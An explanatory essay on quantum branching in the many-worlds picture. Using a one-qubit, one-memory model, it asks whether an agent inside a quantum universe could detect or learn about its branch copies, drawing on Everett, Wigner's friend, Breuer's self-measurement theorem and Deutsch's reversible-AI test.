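# Whether an agent inside a quantum universe could use branching to learn about its own copies

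## What is quantum branching, and in what sense does it copy an agent?

Quantum branching happens when the quantum state of a large system separates into parts that each evolve almost independently of the others. Physicists mostly apply quantum theory to small things like atoms and photons, and treat whoever measures them as outside the theory. But if the theory applies to everything, it also applies to the person, camera or computer making the measurement. An agent that makes a measurement then ends up in several branches, and the version of it in each branch remembers a different result. The American physicist Hugh Everett developed this picture, later called the many-worlds interpretation, in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) places these worlds in the same space and time as our own.

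A model with one qubit and one memory contains most of the physics needed to work out what such an agent could learn about its other versions.

### One qubit, one memory

A qubit is any physical system with two states that a measurement can tell apart, for example an atom that can take a left or a right path. Call the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. In general the qubit is in a superposition of them,

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

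where the complex numbers α and β are the amplitudes. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities: a measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|².

A qubit in superposition behaves differently from one that is secretly 0 or 1, as the Hadamard gate, a standard operation on a quantum computer, shows. The gate turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a qubit starts in |0⟩, one gate makes 0 and 1 equally likely to be measured. If a second gate is applied instead of measuring, the two routes to |1⟩ contribute +½ and −½, which cancel, while the two routes to |0⟩ add up to 1, so the qubit returns to |0⟩ with certainty. A qubit that had secretly been 0 or 1 between the gates would be equally likely to end as 0 or 1. The cancelling is interference, and *A physics lab inside your head* (Violaris, 2023) uses this same pair of gates as the circuit version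 of the double-slit experiment.

Both gates are examples of unitary evolution, the way a quantum state changes under Schrödinger's equation when nothing outside disturbs it. Unitary evolution is deterministic, reversible and linear. Linearity means that each part of a superposition evolves as it would if the other parts were absent, so α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ becomes α times the evolved |0⟩ plus β times the evolved |1⟩. For measurements, textbooks add a different kind of change, called collapse, in which the superposition jumps to one of its terms with the Born probability.

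Suppose there is no collapse, and a measurement is one more unitary process. Give the agent a one-bit memory, itself a qubit, which starts at 0 (so 0 doubles as "blank"). A controlled-NOT gate flips the memory if the measured qubit is 1 and leaves it alone if the qubit is 0. When the qubit has a definite value this is an ordinary measurement, and the memory ends up matching it. When the qubit is in an equal superposition, linearity fixes the result:

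(|0⟩ + |1⟩)|blank⟩/√2 → (|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)/√2.

The second memory state follows from the gate's behaviour in the two ordinary cases, without any added assumption. The same reasoning applies to large objects. In the long version of his thesis, published in Everett, Wheeler and colleagues' *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1973), Everett imagined a device that moves a cannonball one foot to the left if a particle's spin is up and one foot to the right if it is down. If the spin is in a superposition of up and down, the final state contains a cannonball on the left and a cannonball on the right.

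After the controlled-NOT, the qubit and the memory are entangled, meaning that the pair has a state but neither has one of its own. If we now apply a Hadamard gate to the measured qubit, the two routes to |1⟩ still have amplitudes +½ and −½, but one ends with the memory at "sees 0" and the other with the memory at "sees 1". These are different final states, so the amplitudes cannot cancel. Each contributes a probability of ¼, so the result is 1 half the time. A record of the qubit's value is enough to prevent the interference, even if no one ever reads it.

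### When a term becomes a branch

The state now has two terms, but it would be premature to call them branches. A second controlled-NOT undoes the first, wipes the memory and gives the qubit its interference back. There is also a subtler trouble, which Odom (2026) sets out in *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told*. Write |+⟩ and |−⟩ for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The entangled state above is then exactly equal to

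(|+⟩|+⟩ + |−⟩|−⟩)/√2.

In these terms, the memory holds information about the sign between the paths, not about which path the atom took. A lone qubit is therefore an ambiguous record, and Odom attributes this ambiguity to the experimenter's excellent control over the qubit. If we replace the qubit with a container of cold gas that warms up when the atom passes through, the ambiguity goes away in practice. Nobody knows the exact starting state of the gas or can control all its molecules, so "cold" and "hot" are the only readings left.

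This spread of records into the surroundings is called decoherence. In Violaris's circuit, each qubit of the environment receives its own controlled-NOT from the observer, and the state grows to |00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩ (leaving out the normalising factor). To recover interference, someone would have to collect all of those qubits and act on them together. Even weak records suppress interference if there are enough of them. Suppose the two possible final states of each stray photon or air molecule overlap by 0.9, where 1 would mean no record at all. Each particle then multiplies the interference by 0.9, which leaves about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of it after a hundred particles and about 10⁻⁴⁶ after a thousand.

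Still, the total state always evolves coherently. Odom compares branching to breaking an egg, since no law forbids reversing either one, but nobody can do it in practice. Odom adds that the number of branches is partly a matter of taste, since one can count "cold" and "hot" as two branches or count every microscopic arrangement of the gas separately.

Physicists have no agreed exact definition of a branch. In *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, Riedel (2025) lists requirements for one. Branches should form a tree that forks towards the future. In each branch, large-scale quantities should have nearly definite values that follow roughly classical laws. For any measurement that people could feasibly carry out, the whole state should give the same statistics as drawing one branch at random, with probability given by its Born weight. Riedel reviews a proposal by Taylor and McCulloch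 that defines branches by counting elementary operations: two parts of a state are good branches if telling them apart takes few operations and making them interfere takes many. The qubit and its memory fail this test because both tasks take few operations. The state |00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩ passes when it has many qubits, because reading one qubit tells the terms apart but making them interfere involves all of them. However, under this proposal one state can have several incompatible "good" decompositions. A rival definition by Weingarten gives a unique decomposition, but it has a free parameter and a sharp threshold that Riedel suspects does not match the smooth way decoherence proceeds.

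Branching can also happen inside a closed system, such as a sealed laboratory or a whole universe, without an outside environment. Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system*, studied a closed collection of spins under chaotic dynamics with a little disorder. They treated the total spin as the large-scale variable and the detailed arrangement of the individual spins, which no measurement of the total can reveal, as its environment. In simulations with 100 spins, different histories of the total spin left nearly distinct records in that arrangement, and the overlap between two records fell roughly exponentially as the difference between the histories grew.

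However, decoherence alone may not produce observers who remember their past. According to *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026), an isolated system can, under some conditions, have a great many histories that look equally classical, of which only a small fraction contain observers with reliable records of their own past. For questions about agents, it is therefore useful to define a branch as a part of the total quantum state that has its own stable records and evolves almost independently of the other parts.

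### Everett's observer

Everett reached this picture through a puzzle about two observers. According to the University of California, Irvine's archive note on Everett's *The Theory of the Universal Wave Function* (1973), he gave the long thesis to his adviser, John Wheeler, in January 1956. It circulated that spring among physicists including Niels Bohr. Largely because of criticism from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen, Everett and Wheeler cut it to the much shorter version that earned Everett his doctorate in 1957.

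The long version contains a story in which an observer, A, measures a system in a sealed room and writes the result in a notebook. Outside, B knows the quantum state of the entire room and uses Schrödinger's equation to compute what it will be a week later. The computed state contains several notebook entries at once. After a week B opens the door, reads the one entry there, and tells A that the result was undecided until that moment, so A owes his objective existence to B's visit. A replies that if this is right, B has no reason to be proud, because the present scene may itself be waiting on another observer. Lawrence (2025), in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*, notes that Everett wrote this about five years before Eugene Wigner published the similar story that gave the puzzle its usual name, "Wigner's friend". The friend is the agent inside the sealed laboratory, and Wigner, or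 more generally the outside controller, is the agent who can treat that laboratory as one quantum system. Wigner concluded that the friend's consciousness had collapsed the state, whereas Everett dropped collapse altogether.

Everett needed an observer that physics could describe completely, so he chose a machine with sensors and a memory. The memory could be punches in a paper tape, magnetic marks or configurations of brain cells. The machine has perceived an event if its memory contains a record of it, since its later behaviour will depend on that record. A good observation leaves a definite value undisturbed and writes it into the memory, as the controlled-NOT does. Because quantum evolution is linear, Everett could then follow each term of a superposition separately. If the machine measures the same qubit twice, its memory holds "0, then 0" in one term and "1, then 1" in the other, so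 the two results always agree. If it measures ten fresh qubits in turn, the final state has 1,024 terms, each with its own string of ten results, and most of the strings look random. In each term, the machine's memory is just what it would have been if the qubits had collapsed one after another. Everett (1957) called these diverging observer states "branches" in *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics*.

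He also tried to recover the Born rule. Suppose each branch has a weight that depends only on the size of its amplitude, and whenever a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the original. Then the weight must be proportional to the squared amplitude, and the total weight of memory strings with the wrong long-run frequencies shrinks towards zero as the measurements go on. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't explain why an agent should treat a branch's weight as a probability when every branch occurs. Odom reports that physicists still disagree about whether anyone has a satisfactory derivation of the rule.

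Everett thought that whether a measurement turns one observer into two was largely a question of language. In a footnote to the long thesis, he proposed using the singular for the one physical system and the plural for its different experiences. Bryce DeWitt, who co-edited the 1973 volume, went further. As the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett recounts in an essay for Berfrois, DeWitt described a universe that constantly splits, making copies of each observer as it goes. *Reanalysis of Everett's relative-state formulation of quantum mechanics* (2024) objects that Everett's theory describes a single observer in an unusual superposition and has no parallel observers. This disagreement makes little difference to what follows for the agent. The word "copy" need only mean that the final state contains two memories with different contents and, after decoherence, separate futures, which is true on either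 view.

### What the rivals make of the second term

Everett's reading is a minority position. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports on a 2025 *Nature* survey that more than 1,100 researchers answered. Fifteen per cent preferred many worlds, and 36 per cent preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, the loose family of views that goes back to Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct.

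Approaches to quantum mechanics disagree about what happens to the term |1⟩|sees 1⟩ when the agent remembers 0. In spontaneous-collapse theories, a modified Schrödinger equation makes the term die away, so the other version of the agent is gone. In Bohmian mechanics, the term survives as part of a wave that guides particles, but the particles have definite positions and make up only the agent who saw 0. On Carlo Rovelli's relational view, a quantum state describes one system relative to another, so both terms can belong to the agent's state relative to someone outside the laboratory, while the agent has a single result relative to itself. Many Copenhagen supporters, and those who take quantum states to express information or belief, regard the term as part of a calculation and see no reason to believe in a second agent. The existence of branch copies is therefore a contested hypothesis about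 the world.

### Two kinds of copy, and a test for learning about them

Branching is not the only way to copy an agent. If the agent is a program, someone can run it on a second computer. The model shows how different the two operations are. Let another controlled-NOT copy the agent's memory into a second machine:

(|0⟩|sees 0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩|sees 1⟩)/√2.

Two memories inside the same term belong to duplicates, which are instances of the agent within one branch. Memories in different terms belong to branch copies, which are versions of the agent that share a past up to the split. A duplicate needs its own hardware and electricity, and it can send the original a message over a wire. A branch copy needs no extra hardware, and its Born weight may be far smaller or larger than the agent's own. It can't exchange messages with the agent because quantum evolution is linear, which means neither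 term's evolution depends on the presence of the other.

Both sorts of copy are awkward for the usual theory of rational agents. That theory usually treats an agent as separate from its world, with observations coming in through one channel and actions going out through another. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, works this way, and it is too large a computation to fit inside any of the worlds it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that are physical parts of the world they model. An embedded agent is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, can reason about itself, and has no privileged input and output channel. A world much bigger than the agent may also contain other copies of it, and then it is unclear which inputs are "its own". Everett's machine is an embedded agent because its observations are changes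 in a memory that belongs to the quantum state. Turning this into a formal theory is hard, but the physical picture is enough to say what learning would be.

An agent learns about its copies only if some record it can hold is more probable when they exist, or depends on what they do. In symbols, there must be a possible record r for which

P(r | copies exist) > P(r | no copies exist),

or for which P(r) changes when a copy does one thing instead of another. The first condition comes from Bayes' rule, by which evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only as far as they give it different probabilities. The second covers communication and any other influence. A duplicate in the next room passes easily, since it can knock on the wall. The agent's bare reading of its qubit does not: "sees 0" has probability ½ if the other term survives and probability ½ if it has collapsed away. The words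 "can hold" matter as well. An outside controller may gather excellent evidence that a sealed laboratory contained two versions of the friend, but the friend has learned nothing from it unless a record of that evidence reaches the friend's own memory.

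## Can an agent tell from the inside that it has branched?

An agent that has just measured its qubit cannot tell by examining only itself whether a second version of it exists. It can read its memory, run programs on it and test it in any way the laws of physics allow, but according to quantum theory, each possible result has the same probability whether or not the other version exists.

### What the agent finds in its memory

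If the measurement causes no collapse, the qubit and the memory end up in the superposition (|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)/√2. If it does, they end up in either |0⟩|sees 0⟩ or |1⟩|sees 1⟩, with probability ½ each. Physicists call alternatives with ordinary probabilities like these a mixture.

Reading the memory gives "sees 0" half the time in both cases. The agent could instead test whether its memory is in some combination c|sees 0⟩ + d|sees 1⟩, where |c|² + |d|² = 1. In the mixture, the memory passes with probability |c|² when it holds 0 and |d|² when it holds 1, which averages to ½. In the superposition, the part of the state that passes has an amplitude of size |c|/√2 with the qubit at 0 and |d|/√2 with the qubit at 1. These are different final states, so they can't interfere, and the probability is |c|²/2 + |d|²/2 = ½. Running a program on the memory first, or adding blank memory cells,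 changes which test the agent performs, but the probability of passing is still the same in both cases.

This is usually expressed with the reduced state, which describes one part of a larger system and leaves out the rest. Mayburov's *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* (2004) calculates it for unequal amplitudes too, and finds that the observer's reduced state gives the two records the weights |α|² and |β|² for both the superposition and the mixture. *Do qubits dream of entangled sheep?* (Brodutch, Lupu-Gladstein and colleagues, 2020) explains that a reduced state contains everything needed to work out the probabilities for measurements on that part. The paper is more careful about treating the reduced state as a complete description of the part, because that reading fails in Bohmian mechanics and takes a complicated argument even in many worlds. The agent's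 ignorance doesn't depend on that reading, since it follows from the probabilities alone.

Perhaps the agent should ask a blunter question: do I have one definite result? Give it a spare register and a program that writes "yes" there if the memory holds 0, and also if it holds 1. By linearity, the final state is

|yes⟩(|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)/√2,

so the agent answers "yes" with certainty, just as it would after a collapse. Its sense of having seen one thing is therefore no evidence against branching. Everett made this point in a note added to his 1957 paper in proof, where he wrote that no observer would ever be aware of the splitting. The calculation does assume linear evolution, and some proposed nonlinear theories would change the answer.

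In 1939 Fritz London and Edmond Bauer gave introspection more power, crediting observers with a special faculty for knowing their own state that supposedly let them identify one term of the superposition as theirs. Givental (2026), in *Intelligent Qubits*, traces the paradoxes about observed observers to this idea, and replaces the observers with qubits that can reason and exchange information. On the other hand, Adlam (2025), in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?*, notes that no observer inside Everett's universe ever has access to the global state, and asks why anyone should then believe that quantum theory describes such a state.

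### A test on the qubit and the memory together

Only a test that involves both the qubit and the memory can distinguish the superposition from the mixture. Let X be the operation that exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the qubit, or |sees 0⟩ and |sees 1⟩ for the memory. X can also be measured, with possible values +1 and −1. The joint operation X⊗X flips the qubit and the memory together. It exchanges the two terms of the superposition and leaves the state unchanged, so measuring X⊗X always gives +1. Applied to |0⟩|sees 0⟩, it produces |1⟩|sees 1⟩, which has no overlap with the original state, so the average value is 0 and the results +1 and −1 are equally likely. The same is true of |1⟩|sees 1⟩, and therefore of the mixture.

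Ten runs on fresh qubits would therefore all give +1 with certainty for the superposition, and with probability 1/1,024 for the mixture. According to *Typical Worlds* (Barrett, 2019), Everett explicitly recognised that a measurement on the friend, the device and the measured system together could in principle tell the two apart.

The trouble is what the test does to the agent's record. Suppose a third register stores the result of the test. Starting from the term in which the agent saw 0, the state becomes

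½(|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)|+1⟩ + ½(|0⟩|sees 0⟩ − |1⟩|sees 1⟩)|−1⟩.

The memory read 0 before, but it is now equally likely to read 0 or 1. The term in which the agent saw 1 evolves in the same way, except that its |−1⟩ part has the opposite sign. When both terms are present, the |−1⟩ parts cancel and only +1 remains. The agent could try to preserve its original result by photographing the memory beforehand, but the photograph would be another record of the branch, and X⊗X would again give +1 and −1 equally often. An outside controller who runs this test can therefore tell the agent that the result was +1, but the agent's memory is no longer a reliable record of what the agent saw.

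Before the test, the friend can make two conflicting predictions. If the friend remembers 0 and uses the collapsed state, +1 and −1 look equally likely. If the friend uses the full superposition, +1 is certain. Quantum theory normally gives each observer unambiguous probabilities, but here the system under test includes the observer, a situation that *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) treats as a new kind of "self-measurement". *Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory* (2022) proposes that observers who are about to undergo a measurement in a superposition of large-scale states can't make reliable predictions about experiments done afterwards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argues in *It's hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain* that a claim like "the qubit is certainly 0" may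 mean only that a particular measurement would certainly give 0 if someone performed it. The claim may not hold if someone instead performs an incompatible operation on the agent's brain.

### What stray photons do to the test

Stray photons spoil this test, as they do other kinds of interference. Suppose the two possible final states of each photon that scatters off the memory overlap by 0.99. Each photon is then a much weaker record than in the earlier example, where the overlap was 0.9.

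X⊗X flips the qubit and the memory but not the photons, so its average value falls from 1 to the overlap between the photons' two joint states. For N photons, this overlap is 0.99^N, which drops to one half after 69 photons and to about 0.00004 after 1,000. With an average that small, an experimenter would need about half a billion runs just to reduce the statistical noise to the size of the signal. A person or a laptop in a lit room scatters far more than a thousand photons every second.

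Someone who caught all 1,000 photons could include them in the flip and would again get +1 every time. Givental takes the limiting case in which the environment's two states don't overlap at all, so the qubit and the memory on their own are exactly in the mixture. The environment in this case includes the rest of the laboratory, the observer's brain and the thermal photons that escaped while the observer was writing in the lab journal. To test itself, an agent would have to gather all of this, including most of its own body.

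### Detecting the other branch is as hard as swapping with it

Could a perfectly sealed agent do better? For a large one the test is still extremely difficult, and Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, proved a theorem about how difficult. Take two states |x⟩ and |y⟩ of n qubits, for example a live cat and a dead cat with every atom specified. The theorem requires them to be pure, meaning that the description leaves nothing out, and orthogonal, meaning that some measurement could tell them apart perfectly. It compares two tasks:

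- swapping the states, so that |x⟩ becomes |y⟩ and |y⟩ becomes |x⟩;
- telling the equal superpositions (|x⟩ + |y⟩)/√2 and (|x⟩ − |y⟩)/√2 apart.

The two tasks need the same number of elementary quantum gates, up to a constant factor. Distinguishing either superposition from the mixture is essentially the same problem.

Suppose you have a circuit that swaps |x⟩ and |y⟩. Swapping leaves the plus superposition unchanged and multiplies the minus superposition by −1. If a qubit in the state |+⟩ controls the swap, that factor of −1 changes the control to |−⟩, which you can detect by measuring it. Any helper qubits in the swap circuit must return to their starting state, since otherwise they would hold a record that spoils the interference. Conversely, suppose you have a circuit that writes "plus" or "minus" into one qubit. If you run it, reverse the sign of the "minus" part, and then run the circuit's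 inverse, the plus superposition stays the same and the minus superposition changes sign. Since |x⟩ is the sum of the two superpositions divided by √2, and |y⟩ is their difference divided by √2, this swaps |x⟩ and |y⟩.

The result also covers partial success. If a circuit turns |x⟩ into |y⟩ with amplitude a and |y⟩ into |x⟩ with amplitude b, one can use it to tell the superpositions apart with a difference in probability of |a + b|/2. A circuit that turns |x⟩ into |y⟩ perfectly but never turns |y⟩ into |x⟩ gives a difference of ½. The link between the tasks has one exception. A circuit that turns |x⟩ into |y⟩ and |y⟩ into −|x⟩ has a + b = 0, so it gives no difference, and for some pairs of states removing the minus sign takes exponentially more gates. The exception doesn't apply to a cat, because it is easy to check whether a cat is alive and correct the sign. It wouldn't apply to an agent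 with a readable memory either.

Aaronson and colleagues conclude that if Wigner can detect that his friend is in a superposition, he can also swap the friend's mental states. An agent that could detect its own superposition would likewise need equipment able to turn a brain that saw 0 into the brain that saw 1, down to the last atom. No physical law forbids such equipment, but building it for a person would be about as hard as building a machine to raise the dead.

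Waiting doesn't make the job easier. *Wavefunction branching* (Taylor and McCulloch, 2023), which bases its definition of a branch on this theorem, argues that branches effectively only grow further apart under natural evolution, and that attempts to make them interfere will fail without frequent active error correction. Quantum error-correcting codes are the opposite of branches, because they hide the difference between two states from simple measurements and protect the sign between them. An agent whose memory is stored in such a code might stay testable for a long time, but for the same reason its two memory states would not count as good branches.

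Size may also be a problem. Skotiniotis, Dür and Sekatski (2017), in *Macroscopic superpositions require tremendous measurement devices*, calculate that reliably telling a superposition from a mixture takes a device quadratically bigger than the superposition. For a cat, the device would be the size of the Earth. An agent can't carry something that much bigger than itself. However, they also show that superpositions in relative quantities, where one part of the system serves as the reference for another, avoid this requirement, so size is a weaker obstacle than the others.

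### Measuring a whole that contains the measurer

Even with unlimited equipment, an agent can't distinguish every state of a world that includes it, because whatever it knows has to be stored in its own physical state. Suppose its memory has two bits and the whole world, memory included, has three. The memory has four possible states and the world has eight, so some world states must share the same memory state, and the agent can't tell these apart. Adding a bit of memory doesn't help, because it also doubles the number of world states.

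*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for classical and quantum systems, and for deterministic and random evolution. In the quantum case, as Mayburov puts the theorem, an observer can't distinguish two states of the whole system if they give it the same reduced state, as the superposition and the mixture do. Breuer also derives the corollary that an observer can't measure quantum correlations, such as X⊗X, between itself and an outside system. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996) concludes that a measuring apparatus may systematically register a superposition that includes it as a decohered state.

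Mayburov points out that in a mixture the memory is in one definite state on each run, whereas in the superposition its reduced state is the same every time. The two cases therefore differ on individual runs, and the condition of Breuer's theorem fails there. To address this, Mayburov adds a random component to the quantum state to represent what the observer learns on each run. This matters for explaining why an observer sees a single result, but it doesn't give the agent a way to detect its branching, because every test on the memory has the same probabilities in both cases.

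Breuer's theorem prevents an agent from fully knowing its own state, but it allows the agent to know some things about it. A laptop can report its battery charge, and the agent in the model knows that it has measured the qubit and that its memory reads 0. In the three-bit world, the memory can sort the eight states into four groups but can't distinguish the states within a group. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion using a diagonal argument, the type of reasoning behind "this sentence is false". According to this argument, every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it can't observe perfectly, though it may observe many others.

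The theorem alone therefore leaves open whether an agent can know that it has a branch copy. The reduced-state calculation shows that it can't, because the superposition and the mixture belong to the same group of states that the agent cannot tell apart.

### Albert's automaton

In 1983 the philosopher David Albert described a quantum automaton that seems to get around these limits. Yurov, in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, sets out the algebra, which is easy to follow in the one-qubit model. Give the automaton two registers, M and R. M records the qubit in the usual way. R then measures X⊗X on the qubit and M together, and records +1. The state is now

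(|0⟩|M: 0⟩ + |1⟩|M: 1⟩)/√2 ⊗ |R: +1⟩.

The automaton has two accurate predictions. If someone measures the qubit, the result will match M, because the two agree in both terms of the superposition. If someone measures X⊗X on the qubit and M, the result will be +1, as R records. But the qubit's value and X⊗X are incompatible, so no quantum state makes both definite. The uncertainty principle prevents an observer from predicting both quantities with certainty when they belong to systems outside the observer.

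An outsider can't hold the same pair of predictions. To predict the qubit's value, the outsider has to read the qubit or M. Reading either one creates another record of the branch, after which X⊗X gives +1 and −1 equally often. The automaton can hold both predictions because M is both one of them and part of the system that R's prediction is about.

According to *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998), an automaton can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities in this way but can't know both at once. In the model, this seems to be because the certainty of R's prediction depends on M having no single value. If M's reading of 0 amounted to knowledge that the qubit is 0, the state should be |0⟩|M: 0⟩, and X⊗X would then be as likely to be −1 as +1.

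Albert's result is compatible with Breuer's because R measures a correlation between the qubit and M, which are both outside R. R can't measure a correlation between itself and something else, so if it is entangled with a stray photon, nothing in R will reveal that. Albert's automaton also handles only one specially prepared state, while Breuer's theorem is about distinguishing all the states of a whole system.

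The +1 in R is evidence that M is in a superposition, because +1 is certain if M holds both values but has probability ½ if M's measurement caused a collapse. Each run therefore favours the superposition by two to one. The −1 never appears because the two terms cancel it, which is why Barrett holds that Everett's worlds can't be causally closed. But the result doesn't establish that there is a second agent, since Bohmian mechanics also predicts +1 every time. M's two values also aren't branch copies in the full sense, because a few gates can make them interfere. R belongs to neither value, so the automaton has learned something about one of its parts while the rest of it stayed undivided.

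That changes when the rest of the automaton reads the value M recorded. The automaton then splits into one version that remembers "0" and "+1" and another that remembers "1" and "+1". Both can infer that M held two values a moment ago, but neither has evidence that the other exists now, because a collapse at the moment of reading would have left it with the same memories. A further register could test the enlarged system in the same way, but only if it held no record of the value the automaton found. The automaton would split again as soon as that register read the value.

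## What can an agent learn when its branches are brought back together?

An agent that cannot detect its own branching from the inside may still learn of it afterwards if someone outside recombines the branches and reports what happened. The physicist David Deutsch devised such an experiment in 1985, in which the agent is an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. The agent measures a qubit, and an outside controller then undoes the measurement. The agent is left with a note in its own words confirming that it saw one definite result, but it has no memory of which one.

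### Deutsch's test

The friend has to be a program because nobody knows how to run a person backwards. Cavalcanti (2020), in *The view from a Wigner bubble*, notes that even a room shielded from electromagnetic and nuclear influences might leak a record of the result through gravity. A program on a quantum computer is easier to isolate and reverse, and according to Violaris, this led Deutsch to the first proposal for a universal quantum computer. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, wrote that the test would have to wait for both quantum computers and true artificial intelligence. He ended the paper by remarking that a program for testing Everett's interpretation exists, and left readers to write it. A 2011 blog post, *mythical man 26 years*, noted that the wait was still going on.

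The test has five steps:

1. The qubit starts in |+⟩, and the friend's memory and a sheet of paper are blank.
2. The friend measures the qubit, which gives (|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)|blank paper⟩/√2.
3. The friend writes "I see one definite result" and passes the paper out. The words are the same in both terms, so the state is (|0⟩|sees 0⟩ + |1⟩|sees 1⟩)|note⟩/√2.
4. The outside controller reverses the measurement but not the writing, which leaves |+⟩|blank⟩|note⟩.
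5. The controller tests the qubit for |+⟩ by applying a Hadamard gate and reading it. A reading of 0 is a pass.

If the whole process is unitary, the qubit passes every time. If the friend's measurement caused a collapse, step 4 leaves the qubit in |0⟩ or |1⟩, and either state passes half the time. Under collapse, the probability of n passes in a row is therefore 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for twenty runs. The test distinguishes the two cases best when the amplitudes are equal. For a qubit that starts in α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, collapse predicts a pass rate of |α|⁴ + |β|⁴, which is ½ for equal amplitudes but 0.82 when |α|² is 0.9.

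The controller acts on the qubit and the friend together, which *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics* (2025) identifies as the difference from Wigner's original story. Nurgalieva and Renner (2021), in *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments*, note that undoing the measurement and then testing for |+⟩ gives the same outcome as measuring the whole laboratory directly for the superposition. Deutsch's test is thus a version of the joint test X⊗X, except that it resets the friend's memory.

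The note must not carry any information about the result, a condition that Brukner (2018), in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*, calls centrally important. In Violaris's three-qubit circuit, two gates flip a "record" qubit if the friend's memory matches the measured qubit, whichever value they share. If the note contained the result, or a stray photon carried it off, that would leave a record of the branch, and the qubit would pass only half the time even without a collapse. A failure therefore doesn't show that a collapse happened, but a long run of passes is strong evidence against one. This holds even with imperfect equipment, because under collapse the chance of at least 90 passes in 100 runs is about 10⁻¹⁷.

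### What the friend keeps and loses

After the test, the friend can read its own note and the list of passes. Twenty passes in twenty runs favour "no collapse" over "collapse" by about a million to one. The friend could never get this evidence by introspection. But there is only one version of the friend again by the time it reads the list, so the evidence is about two memory states that existed for a while and then merged.

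Fully undoing the measurement erases its result. Suppose a trace of the result survives the undoing, in two possible states that overlap by s. The qubit then passes the test with probability (1 + s)/2. Someone who examines the trace instead of running the test can guess the result correctly with probability at most (1 + √(1 − s²))/2. With a faint trace, s = 0.9, the qubit passes 95 per cent of the time and the guess is correct at most 72 per cent of the time. With a perfect trace, s = 0, the result can be known for certain, but the qubit passes only half the time. If the qubit passes every time, no trace of the result remains in the friend's memory or anywhere else.

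In *Observing The Observer*, Vedral (2016) describes the experiment with a human friend, Bob, who shares a room with a cat, a radioactive atom and a poison that is released if the atom decays. Alice, who controls the room from outside, pushes a paper under the door to ask whether the cat is in a definite state, and Bob writes that it is. Alice then reverses everything except the writing. If Bob saw a dead cat, the cat is alive again and Bob has no memory of its death. Vedral compares this with a photon that meets a mirror. The mirror recoils if it reflects the photon and stays still if the photon passes through, so it corresponds to both the cat and Bob. Sending the photon back reverses the process, and properly conducted experiments of this sort show no sign of collapse. Because a mirror can't write a note as Bob does, these experiments leave open whether observation by an agent makes a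 difference.

### A bet in the middle of the experiment

In the sequel, *Observing The Observer II* (Vedral, 2018), Alice sends Bob a second message before she reverses anything. She tells him that he is in a superposed state, with one version seeing a live cat and another a dead one. She can even write down the equation for the laboratory's state. The message is the same in both branches, so it doesn't disturb the interference, and each version of Bob now knows about the other. Vedral avoids a conflict with the uncertainty principle by pointing out that Bob is entangled with the cat, the poison and the atom, so his own reduced state is a mixture rather than a superposition.

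Alice then announces that she will reverse the experiment, and offers Bob a bet on what he will see at the end. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the cat is alive. If Bob thinks his observation caused a collapse, he gives the reversal only an even chance of restoring the starting state, so the ticket is worth $50 to him. If he trusts Alice and quantum theory, it is worth $100. Vedral advises Bob to bet that the cat will be alive, and this applies equally to the version of Bob who is looking at a dead cat.

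Bob has to rely on Alice's word that there is a superposition, since neither version of him can reach the other to check. Alice could run joint tests on the laboratory and send Bob the results, which would give him evidence if he trusts her. But such a test may change what his memory records about the cat, as it did for the agent in the one-qubit model.

Cavalcanti imagines a similar wager between Eugene, the outside controller, and Franz, an artificial intelligence inside the quantum computer. Before the run, Franz would be willing to bet on seeing 0 at odds set by |α|². But Franz could collect only inside the laboratory, and any payment that depended on the result would be another record that Eugene had to undo. Franz does bet on interference, which both of them can settle after the run, and wins.

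### Which theories the test separates

Deutsch presented the experiment as a crucial test between Everett's interpretation and the conventional one. Brukner (2015), in *On the quantum measurement problem*, sees no need for the two to predict different results, and lists three ways the experiment could turn out:

- The friend reports a definite result and the interference fails, which would mean that quantum theory breaks down for brains or large objects.
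- The friend reports no definite result and the interference succeeds, so the friend experienced some kind of "blurred reality".
- The friend reports a definite result and the interference succeeds.

Only the last is compatible with unmodified quantum theory, in which linearity makes the friend report a definite result every time. Everett's followers explain this by saying that there are two versions of the friend. Brukner explains it in a Copenhagen style, by saying that a result is a fact only relative to an observer. Some Copenhagen supporters might argue that once a result exists anywhere, even in the friend's brain, the state collapses for everyone. Brukner suspects that Deutsch had this variant of the Copenhagen view in mind and doubts that many people hold it.

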